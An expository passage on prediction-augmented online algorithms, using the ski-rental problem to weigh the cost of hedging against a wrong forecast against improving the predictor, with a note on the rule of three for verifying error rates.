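The protection is easiest to justify when it gives up little if the prediction is right and the loss without it has no limit. Suppose the forecast is for a short season and a skier plans to buy skis on day B. If the forecast is right, the skier pays nothing extra. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most 2B − 1 instead of an unlimited rental bill, so anyone who can afford that much has little reason to refuse the plan.

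Protection against a wrong long forecast costs money when the forecast is right. With B = 100 and λ = 0.1, the skier rents for 9 days and then buys, paying 109 in a long season instead of the 100 for buying at once. If the season lasts only a day, the skier pays 1 instead of 100. If those were the only two outcomes, waiting would save money on average if more than about one long forecast in 12 were wrong. With a more reliable forecast, the skier would save money on average by buying at once. Waiting would then be a form of insurance, and its value would depend on whether the skier could bear the loss from buying for a one-day season.

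Improving the predictor can help more than any change to the rule. In the earlier analysis of ski rental, reducing the error rate of long forecasts from 10% to 1% lowered the limit on the expected ratio from 1.6 to about 1.2. No deterministic rule could have achieved a limit that low at the 10% error rate. In weather forecasting, newer learned ensembles outperformed the physics-based one on heat records in 2022 without using it as a fallback. A better predictor also helps on ordinary days, when a fallback usually adds nothing.

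Training improves a predictor only for conditions that engineers have data on or can simulate, which excludes some of the shifts that cause the largest losses. Engineers also have to measure the lower error rate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 test cases without a failure, and those cases may no longer be representative after a shift. The skier who planned to buy on day 100 after a short forecast limited the loss without needing to know the error rate.
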